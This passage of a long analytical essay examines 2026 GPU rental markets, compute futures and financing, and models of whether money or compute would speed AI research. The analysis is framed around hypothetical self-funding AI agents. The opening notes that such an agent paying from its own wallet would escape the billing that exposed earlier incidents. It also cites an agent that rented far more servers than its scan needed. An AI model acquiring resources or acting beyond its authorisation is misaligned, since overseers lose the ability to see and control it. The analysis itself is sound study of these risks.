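
The way people discover these incidents also limits what we can learn from the reports about self-funding agents. The DN42 operator and the Codex subscriber both found out because they had to pay the bill. If an agent paid for its servers from its own wallet, nobody else would receive a bill, and the host would see only a customer who paid on time.

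## How much computing power money can buy

Even an agent that reliably paid its bills would have had trouble renting chips in early 2026, because many providers had none left. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a search for a cluster of 64 H100 or H200 chips. Half the providers had sold out, and most expected no chips of that generation to become available as existing contracts ended. (SemiAnalysis is a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute and sometimes arranges rentals itself.) The self-funding agent in the earlier growth example would have needed 200 chips after a year of reinvesting its profits.

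### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s. That total had been doubling about every seven months, so it is probably far higher now. Cloud giants such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft own a large share of this computing power. Smaller firms known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, specialise in renting out Nvidia chips. Some AI developers also own chips and sometimes rent them to others. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, rents its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

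Newcomers can rent only the chips that nobody has already reserved. SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by length of contract:

| Length of contract | Typical customers | How the price is set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3 months | Anyone, often using whatever capacity is left over | A fixed list price that providers rarely change |
| 3 months to about 3 years | AI start-ups and smaller laboratories | Private negotiation, usually with part of the rent in advance |
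| 4 to 5 years | Large AI laboratories | Private negotiation over clusters of roughly 24,000 to 48,000 chips or more |

Most of the money is in the two longer categories. In spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Laboratories were also renewing contracts for older chips, in some cases until 2028, which kept those chips off the market. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. These reports don't give what share of chips a newcomer could rent, but it was evidently close to zero for several months.

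Very rich buyers also had trouble getting enough compute. Tunguz, an investor who writes about compute prices, quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying the company was passing up projects because it lacked compute.

Customers have claimed much of the future supply too. By October 2026, tenants had signed just under $1 trillion of non-cancellable data-centre leases that year, according to *Datacenters 2027*, another SemiAnalysis report (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026).

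### Rents in 2026

The best record of contract prices is SemiAnalysis's index for renting an H100 for one year. It rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Each figure is the midpoint of the range covering the middle half of contracts, which was $1.45 to $1.95 in October and $2.00 to $2.70 in March.

Many analysts had expected prices to fall, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from coding agents and from tools that generate images and video. Supply also fell short because memory prices rose so steeply that manufacturers charged much more for AI servers, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

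Blackwell rents rose faster, from $2.75 an hour to $4.08 in two months in early 2026, according to gmays. By November, Ornn, which compiles an index from completed rentals, put the B200 (a Blackwell chip) at close to $10 an hour. If those figures are comparable, B200 rents more than doubled between the two dates. But Silicon Data, a rival index publisher, recorded a rise in spot rents of only 28% between May and November, as 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported. Over the same period, prices rose by 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts, so buyers who wanted chips immediately faced the largest increase.

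Rents then fell. The table shows Ornn's figures, as reproduced in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The peaks are calculated from the reported percentage falls.

| Chip | Peak | Rent in late November | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B200 | About $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | About $7.77 (November 11) | $6.53 | 16% |
| B300 | About $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

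That week, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Small customers had been paying a premium because chips were scarce. The new rates were about the same as what SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google for bulk orders, so most of that premium had disappeared.

Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below the current rent. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" at about the same time.

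It is too early to call this a glut. Elon Musk replied that only deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, and that some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk rents out GPUs, so he has an obvious interest in high prices. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) also showed a mixed market in the week to November 28. The B200's implied rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the H100's and H200's also rose, while the B300's fell 5.7%.

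Even at the lower price, those 50,000 H200s would cost $6 million a day to rent. All the money spent in ten months of genuine x402 trade on Base would cover at most three and a half days.

### Why the indexes disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two measures of H100 rents in mid-October, $2.74 and $3.53 an hour, without naming the publisher of either. Their methods explain much of the 79-cent difference. The lower figure is based on completed rentals from neoclouds and gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers negotiate discounts. The higher figure is the median of 36 rates advertised by 34 providers, whether or not anyone pays them.

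The difference in rent could decide whether a small business survives. The agent in the growth example, which earned $700 a day from eight H100s, would keep $174 a day at the lower rent and $22 at the higher one. A newcomer without a negotiating record would probably pay close to the advertised price.

Price indexes differ just as much for newer chips. In early December, they ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour for the B200, a difference of 35%. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, yet Ornn's November figure for it is more than twice the October transaction price for the H100. Better memory is valuable for running large models, but some of that gap probably comes from comparing different indexes.

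A price index can also stay nearly flat during a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that combines prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and surveys. Its H100 figure was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Over the same months, the price of one-year contracts rose 38%, and from February SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out. The index barely moved because providers kept their list prices fixed even as they ran out of chips. SemiAnalysis considers the share of chips in use a better guide to short-term demand than the price.

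The index also rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step. This filters out faulty data, but it might also exclude a real jump caused by a sudden large order.

### How a large order moves the price

The effect of a big purchase depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the amount on offer grows when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which other customers cut back. For a fairly small order,

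price rise ≈ share of capacity wanted ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

Suppose that 100,000 H100s are available at $3 an hour, other customers are using all of them, and a newcomer wants 5,000, or 5%. Suppose also that the elasticity of supply is 0.05 and the elasticity of demand is 0.20, for a total of 0.25. The price then rises by 5% ÷ 0.25, or 20%, to $3.60. At that price, owners find another 1,000 chips to rent out, and existing customers give up 4,000. The newcomer pays $18,000 an hour instead of $15,000. The other customers' total bill rises from $300,000 an hour for 100,000 chips to $345,600 for 96,000.

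| Share of capacity wanted | Elasticities add up to 0.25 | Add up to 0.5 | Add up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The formula underestimates the price rise for very large orders. For a buyer who wants a fifth of the market, it gives a rise of 80%, but the true rise is about 134% if the elasticities stay the same as the price climbs.

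The total of 0.25 is an assumption, though a low number is reasonable over a few weeks because nobody can build a data centre in that time. SemiAnalysis also argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so customers would accept much higher rents before using less. The firm earns money from this market, and its spring prediction that rents were more likely to rise than to fall was right until the autumn.

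Available capacity is harder to define. If 95% of chips are under long contracts, an order for 0.25% of all chips is 5% of what remains. But SemiAnalysis heard of customers under these contracts dividing up their clusters and subletting them, and a higher price would encourage more of them to do so. A buyer can therefore reach more capacity by paying more, though finding and negotiating with each tenant takes time.

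When providers keep their list prices fixed, a large buyer may use up the available chips without seeing the price rise. The next customer then has to wait or pay much more elsewhere. In early 2026, some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour per chip for spare B200 capacity at Amazon.

A thousand self-funding agents that rent five chips each push up the price as much as a single agent that rents 5,000. Because the agents' growth is so sensitive to rental prices, a successful population could slow itself down by bidding for chips. The effect would be weaker if the agents grew slowly enough for supply to keep up.

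### Why training needs chips in one place

A large training run needs chips that can exchange data very quickly. The developer splits each round of calculation among thousands of chips, and in the usual method they must combine their results before the next round starts. Suppose that a round takes four seconds to calculate and one second to combine. The chips are then working 80% of the time. If a slower connection stretches the second step to 16 seconds, they work 20% of the time, and the customer still pays for every hour. (These numbers are illustrative.)

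*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, and rented the site out instead. A buyer who collects a few hundred chips from each of twenty providers would probably have at least as much trouble connecting them. Researchers can train models across distant sites by having the sites exchange results less often, but it is difficult to match the efficiency of a single large cluster.

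Spot markets rarely offer such clusters. Providers mostly use them to sell spare capacity and can often take a machine back at short notice, which may interrupt the whole run. Large laboratories instead contract for an entire cluster years ahead and help design its storage and networking.

Running a finished model is much less demanding, because each copy can work independently. A small model fits on one chip. The largest ones run best on dozens of linked chips, such as the 72 in an Nvidia GB300 rack, but a provider can put these racks anywhere. It is therefore much easier to use money on the spot market to run more copies of existing agents than to train a new frontier model. If Musk is right that small deployments are getting cheaper while connected clusters get more expensive, that difference is growing.

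### What a more liquid market would change

A more liquid market would put idle chips to work sooner. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, citing brokers, that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for tenants. Finding a tenant through a broker takes time, and the chips may earn nothing in the meantime. If 10% of all chips were idle and better trading halved that, the amount of working compute would rise by about 6%, which would be a useful but one-time gain.

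Liquidity also matters to the people who finance data centres. A lender who knows what a chip would earn if the tenant left can accept a lower interest rate. BCG, a consultancy, lists cheaper borrowing for data-centre companies among the main benefits of a more open market. It expects the market to grow from $360 billion in 2025 to about $2.3 trillion in 2030. Cheaper borrowing would lead to more construction, so this benefit could compound, unlike the benefit of faster reallocation.

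A liquid market would also help a buyer with no reputation. Today, such a buyer has to persuade a salesperson, and some large neoclouds no longer rent out single machines. On an exchange with standard terms, anyone who had the money and passed any identity checks could buy.

### Futures contracts for compute

On August 11, 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs the world's largest derivatives exchanges, announced two futures contracts with Silicon Data. Futures contracts fix the price of something in advance. One would track Silicon Data's index of H100 rents and the other its index of B200 rents. Each contract represents a month's rent for one chip.

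Suppose a company expects to need 1,000 H100s next March and buys 1,000 futures contracts at $2.80 an hour. If the index rises to $3.50, the company gains 70 cents an hour on each contract, or about $511,000 over the month's roughly 730 hours. That covers the extra rent, so its net cost stays at $2.80 an hour for each H100. If the index falls, the company loses on the futures but pays less rent. A company that rents out H100s can take the other side of the contracts to guarantee its income.

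This arrangement gives the company money, but the company still has to find 1,000 H100s. In early 2026, when on-demand chips were sold out, it might have failed to find them. A contract tied to an index that stayed flat during that time, as SemiAnalysis's composite did, would have paid almost nothing, though Silicon Data's index could have behaved differently. The hedge also works poorly when the buyer's own rent differs from the index, which the October gap between $2.74 and $3.53 suggests would be common.

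Futures could still increase supply indirectly. A builder that had locked in its rents could borrow more easily, and investors could use a public price for next year's compute to judge whether another data centre was worth building. Silicon Data already publishes estimates of future prices. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), its April estimates showed that long contracts were not always cheaper than renting on demand, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of having chips.

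CME planned to start trading the contracts on October 5, subject to review. *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, in The Information, reported that CME missed that date because the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had not approved them. In late October, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By October 29 the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to a request for views on compute derivatives, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Even if the CFTC approves the contracts, the market will need time to attract enough traders to be useful for large hedges.

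### Borrowing to buy or rent chips

Buyers who can make a long commitment pay much less per hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by the yearly price of one megawatt of data-centre capacity. To convert that price into an hourly rent per chip, the last column uses SemiAnalysis's figures, which imply that a megawatt supports about 480 GB300 chips. The result is only a rough guide because it assumes that every megawatt holds GB300s in constant use.

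| Contract | Yearly price per megawatt | Approximate rent per chip-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave, 3 to 6 months | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| SpaceX to Anthropic and Google, 90 days' notice after an initial period (HSBC estimate) | $22 million to $50 million | $5.20 to $11.90 |
| IREN, 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $4.80 |
| IREN to Nvidia, 5 years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | $4.30 to $4.40 |
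| Nscale average, 5 years | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| IREN to Microsoft, 5 years | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

The table overstates the discount for long contracts because some of them are older. Microsoft, for example, signed with IREN in late 2025, before most of the rise in rents. But the discount is still large, and the way builders borrow helps explain it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of building a megawatt at about $50 million. A builder takes in that much in 15 months at the short-term price, but neither it nor its lender can count on that price lasting. A five-year contract with a reliable tenant removes most of the risk. SemiAnalysis reports that neoclouds use such contracts to borrow on good terms for the length of the contract. Sometimes a cloud giant signs the lease and passes the compute on to an AI laboratory, which lets the builder borrow against the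 giant's credit rating.

The advance rate is the share of an asset's value that a lender will lend. As an illustration, a builder needs $10 million of its own money for a $50 million megawatt of computing capacity if the advance rate is 80%, and $25 million if it is 50%. The same savings therefore pay for only 40% as many chips at the lower rate. Falling rents can reduce lending by lowering the chips' value as collateral, and may also lead lenders to lower the advance rate.

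Companies still finance most data centres one project at a time, with a mix of loans, shares, customers' advance payments and supplier credit. Nvidia wants to make this financing routine by bringing in long-term investors, who would judge each project partly on the future value of its chips. The announced total is $500 billion, but SiliconANGLE cautions that this is not a single pool of money and that the agreements are not yet final.

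Tenants also need cash in advance. SemiAnalysis assumes that customers pay 25% up front in its prices for contracts of three months or more. At $2.35 an hour per GPU, renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs $20.6 million, of which $5.1 million is due at the start. That is three months' rent, compared with the 30 days assumed in the growth example.

An agent with a sponsor can use the sponsor's credit to get these terms. An agent without one cannot sign for them, so it would have to rent for short periods at the highest prices, from the part of the market that sells out first. A wealthy agent might get around this by paying a year's rent in advance, or by having a human-run company sign for it, though the company could then cancel.

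### What limits supply over months and years

Over a few months, the supply of computing power is limited to chips that already exist and machines already on order. In early 2026, the wait for new Blackwell clusters stretched to June or July, and customers were booking most of them before they opened. Paying more could move a buyer up the queue but did little to shorten the overall wait.

Money doesn't always decide who gets chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says Nvidia steers chips towards neoclouds so that a few cloud giants don't control the market, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that some companies that rent compute and resell it have started buying their own chips because capacity is so hard to get.

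Over one or two years, factories and construction sites limit how much computing power money can buy. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that builders will add about 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, roughly as much as the whole world had built by the end of 2024. That would be enough for about 24 million GB300 chips. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis has the better evidence, since it counts more than 24 gigawatts at just 40 sites that are in advanced construction and due in 2027. But it sells this data, and it acknowledges shortages of workers, late equipment and difficulty raising money.

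The same report suggests that memory and processors could replace buildings and power as the main limit in 2027 or 2028, and finished buildings may then have to wait for chips. Most advanced AI processors come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, and SemiAnalysis describes capacity on TSMC's newest production lines as very tight. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Patel expects the memory shortage to last for years and prices to rise a further two to three times, according to 张 in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*.

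Patel also predicts that compute will stay scarce permanently, because better models create uses for it faster than anyone can build more. The unsold servers of November 2026 are some evidence against this, at least for older chips and small clusters. Shortages can also end abruptly, because customers who panic and reserve more compute than they need later try to get rid of the excess.

Power and permits take longest to get. Connecting to the electricity grid, getting permission to build and constructing a data centre can take years however much the builder spends, according to a post on a forum run by CFA UK, a professional body for investors. Developers have put their own power plants next to data centres to avoid the queue for the grid, but these plants need gas turbines, and demand from data centres has pushed up turbine prices.

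## Whether more money and compute would speed up AI development

An agent that rents another thousand chips may not speed up AI development. Chips run the experiments, but a person or an AI system also has to think of the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Economists count this work as research labour either way. How much the extra chips would help depends on whether research is short of compute or labour, and on how well one can replace the other.

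### A cap that more labour can't lift

Economists often describe this with a production function, a formula that calculates output from inputs:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, such as the rate at which algorithms improve. K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If r is below zero, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a severe shortage of the other. If r is between 0 and 1, the elasticity is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes.

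If a is 0.5 and r is −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2KL/(K + L). A laboratory that starts with one unit of each input produces one unit of research. If it doubles its labour by running AI researchers, output rises to 1.33. Ten times the labour gives 1.82, and a hundred times gives 1.98. Even unlimited labour would only double the original output, because the researchers would have to share the same chips. Doubling the compute raises the cap from 2 to 4.

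For any negative r, the cap is a^(1/r) times the compute. The table keeps compute at one unit and a at 0.5.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |

AI researchers also run on chips, so money for chips can increase both the number of AI researchers and the compute for experiments. A laboratory that doubled both would double its output in every row of the table. The cap matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster with no new hardware. Such an explosion would soon stall if r is well below zero, and extra chips would then be very valuable. If r is close to zero or above it, AI researchers could get much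 further without extra chips.

### What laboratories' budgets reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from how AI companies responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more compute per employee if it can easily replace people with compute, and only slightly more if it can't. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combine estimates of headcount, pay, GPU rental prices and the compute that went into each company's models.

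The baseline analysis gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. An alternative analysis replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

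An invented example shows how the same spending can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory buys 50 times as much of it per employee. Measured by total compute, the laboratory responds strongly to the lower price, with an elasticity of about 1.7. Also suppose that its largest models now need 100 times as much compute. An experiment at that size then costs ten times as much as before, relative to wages, and the laboratory runs half as many per employee. Measured by experiments, it responds weakly to a large price rise, with an elasticity of about 0.3.

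So the answer depends on whether researchers need large experiments, which spending data can't show. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute over time. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this holds the number of large experiments constant, which could badly distort the alternative estimate. The assumed ratio may also be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs.

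The baseline result is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a different price calculation lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1. In a later paper with Cunningham and others, they call their earlier findings inconclusive.

### Early or late limits

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson argues that compute probably wouldn't hold back a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. He was replying to Epoch AI, which had cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, equivalent to a substitution parameter, r, of about −0.4. At that value, if compute stayed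 fixed, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today.

Davidson considers factories a poor guide to AI research. Most such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than having smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as the company's best would speed up progress sixfold. Industries also adapt to use whatever has become abundant, and Davidson suggests fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. They might design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or test ideas on smaller models.

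Davidson also argues that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If an algorithm needs half as much compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so both inputs grow during the explosion. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better software doesn't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

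This answer is good but incomplete. Laboratories were hiring rapidly over the same period, which may have compensated for fewer large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If some improvements help mainly in large models, researchers who test only small ones could miss them.

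Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the exact value within that range matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But it seems to matter sooner, because in the table, with 1,000 times the labour, output is three times as high when r is 0 as when it is −0.2. Davidson calls his note rough. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

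His caps also depend on setting a at 0.5. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of laboratories' research spending. In a competitive market, each input's share of spending should match its contribution to output, which would put a at about two thirds too. The cap then falls from 32 to about 8 when r is −0.2, and from nearly 6 to under 3 when r is −0.4.

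Ho and Whitfill raise a different problem that would apply even without a cap. In the standard model, an explosion requires that doubling research input more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Their estimates of this return are very uncertain and fall on both sides of the threshold, but they come from years when staff and compute were both growing. If compute stops growing and the elasticity is 1, only labour, which makes up a third of the input, keeps increasing. The returns then fall by a factor of three, which puts all the central estimates below the threshold. Davidson, by contrast, considers the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion at the same elasticity.

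Much of this disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly. Companies could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover, or check how often an algorithm that works in small training runs also works in large ones. The results would be much better evidence than spending data, but few organisations could run the full test because it needs enough compute for a frontier training run.

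Expert opinion differs partly by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier laboratories. Laboratory staff see the newest systems, but they also work for companies that benefit from high expectations.

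### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the most detailed case that bottlenecks will slow the effects of AI on the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, total output is multiplied by

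(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the cap from the production function in another form. The tasks that machines still do badly are the "weak links" that limit everything else. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise total output by only about 2%. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by 50% at the same elasticity, or by about 18% with the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

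Growth does accelerate in their full model, because automation spreads to more tasks over time. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. That is impossible, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the pace of automation. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

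AI research is far more computerised than the economy as a whole, so it may have fewer weak links, but it probably has some. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary steps, where AI can improve only one. If both steps start with equal amounts of compute, eliminating the compute needed for one only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

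### Models in which AI pays for more compute

Some newer models include a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, revenue pays for more chips, and more chips produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of such a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in capabilities raises revenue by 2%, and that 1% more training compute improves capabilities by 0.3%. The strength of the loop is then 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Broadly, progress keeps accelerating without outside help if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. A loop through revenue could therefore push the total above 1 even if better software alone couldn't.

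They estimate the strength of the software loop but not the revenue loop, which they expect to be slower. For acceleration to be sustained with compute fixed, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. That gain has been rising, so they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

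Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about acceleration. Their model links research in different sectors, so better software can speed up other research, and the extra output can fund still more. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, so the speed of that takeover largely explains why this forecast differs from Jones and Tonetti's slow one.

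Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* argues that new hardware makes sustained acceleration more likely. It estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration, compared with 65% for better chip designs alone and 80% for making more chips alone. These are informed guesses rather than results from data.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, compares two extremes: "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and "Agent World", where AI agents can replace people and copy themselves. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, although the median difference is 2.6 points. Faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising, because the model ties growth in Tool World to the human population.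 The model also assumes that Agent World has solved its safety problems.

The growth gap between Agent World and Tool World depends most on how many agents a given amount of compute can run and how much the economy invests in compute. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of simulations, when Agent World has inefficient agents and very little compute. So in this model, giving agents more independence does little unless they also have enough compute.

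### Whose chips would the agent be using?

None of these models distinguishes an agent's money from a company's. An agent that buys for a laboratory can speed up the laboratory's research only by making better purchases. A self-funding agent adds its own money, but over a few months most of its purchases would move existing chips from one user to another.

In the earlier example of price impact, a newcomer rented 5,000 chips, and existing customers gave up 4,000 of them. An agent in the newcomer's place would speed up AI research only if it did more of that research with 5,000 chips than those customers would have done with 4,000.

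Suppose the agent uses all its chips for AI research. If it outbid start-ups that were also using all their chips for AI research, it must get at least 80% as much research out of each chip as they did to avoid slowing AI development. If the start-ups were using only half their chips for research, the agent needs to get only 40% as much from each chip as they got from each chip they used for research. If it outbid customers who were making advertising videos, any useful research it does speeds up AI development, though people who wanted the videos lose out.

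But a self-funding agent can't use every chip for research, because it needs some of them to earn the rent. In the growth example, a unit of eight chips earned $700 a day and cost $553. If the agent spent its entire surplus on chips for research, it would use about 21% of its chips that way, or 1,050 out of 5,000. Even if it were as good at research as the customers it outbid, AI research would speed up only if those customers had been using less than about 26% of their chips for it, and would slow down if they had been using more.

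The highest bid for a resource is a reasonable guide to private profit but a poor guide to research value, although economists usually expect the highest bidder to have the most valuable use for it. A new algorithm may earn its discoverer very little if everyone can copy it, and a fraud can be profitable without contributing to AI development. An agent looking for revenue would tend to choose whatever makes money, and if it has to cover next week's rent, it can't wait long for a discovery.

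Agents might still use chips better in some ways, since they can work all night, rent capacity when it is cheap, and stop a failing experiment within minutes. But the evidence so far on their buying decisions is not encouraging. The agent that scanned DN42 rented five large servers for a job that one small server could have done.

### Agents' earnings and laboratories' bills

The calculation changes if agents' earnings pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have built, but the sums would have to be very large. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 costs $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day. After a year without competitors, the agent in the growth example would have 25 units with a combined surplus of about $1.3 million a year, enough to pay for 47 minutes of that lease. No agent in the published trials has come close to earning that much.

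The agent would need about 280,000 units, or 2.2 million H100s, to cover the whole lease. If it kept doubling its units every 78 days, it would reach that number in just under four years. But competition and rising rents would probably stop it long before then.

Even a billion dollars would add little to the world's supply of compute. Data-centre capacity costs about $50 million a megawatt, so a billion dollars would pay for 20 megawatts, or 100 megawatts if lenders put up 80% of the cost. SemiAnalysis expects builders to add 50 gigawatts in 2027, which is 500 times those 100 megawatts.

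AI companies already turn revenue into compute on a much larger scale. Anthropic's revenue in July 2026 was equivalent to $65 billion a year, and OpenAI's had passed $40 billion by August, according to *Financial Times* figures that Willison (2026) collected. These figures show how much money is available, though not how much is budgeted for compute. An agent that buys inference from Anthropic adds to this revenue just as any other customer does. Agents' earnings would therefore increase investment in compute only if the money came from customers who would not otherwise have spent it on AI, or if agents reinvested a larger share of it than companies do.

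An agent could probably help AI development much more by saving compute than by earning money. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that discovered better algorithms and cut the training time of language models by 1%. Saving 1% on a bill as large as Anthropic's Colossus lease would be worth $150 million a year, more than 100 times the yearly surplus of the agent with 25 units. An agent would need access to a laboratory's code to do this work, but it wouldn't need its own money.

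### Agents that already direct research

Agents inside laboratories are starting to get this access. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. The estimate doesn't measure how much of the compute budget Claude could commit without permission.

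Agents are also getting better at the decisions that determine how a laboratory uses its chips. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at choosing what to do next at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, although the article doesn't make clear whether this means Claude's choice was better or just as good. Agents have also become good at reproducing published results from the original code and data. Their success rate on CORE-Bench, which tests this ability, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

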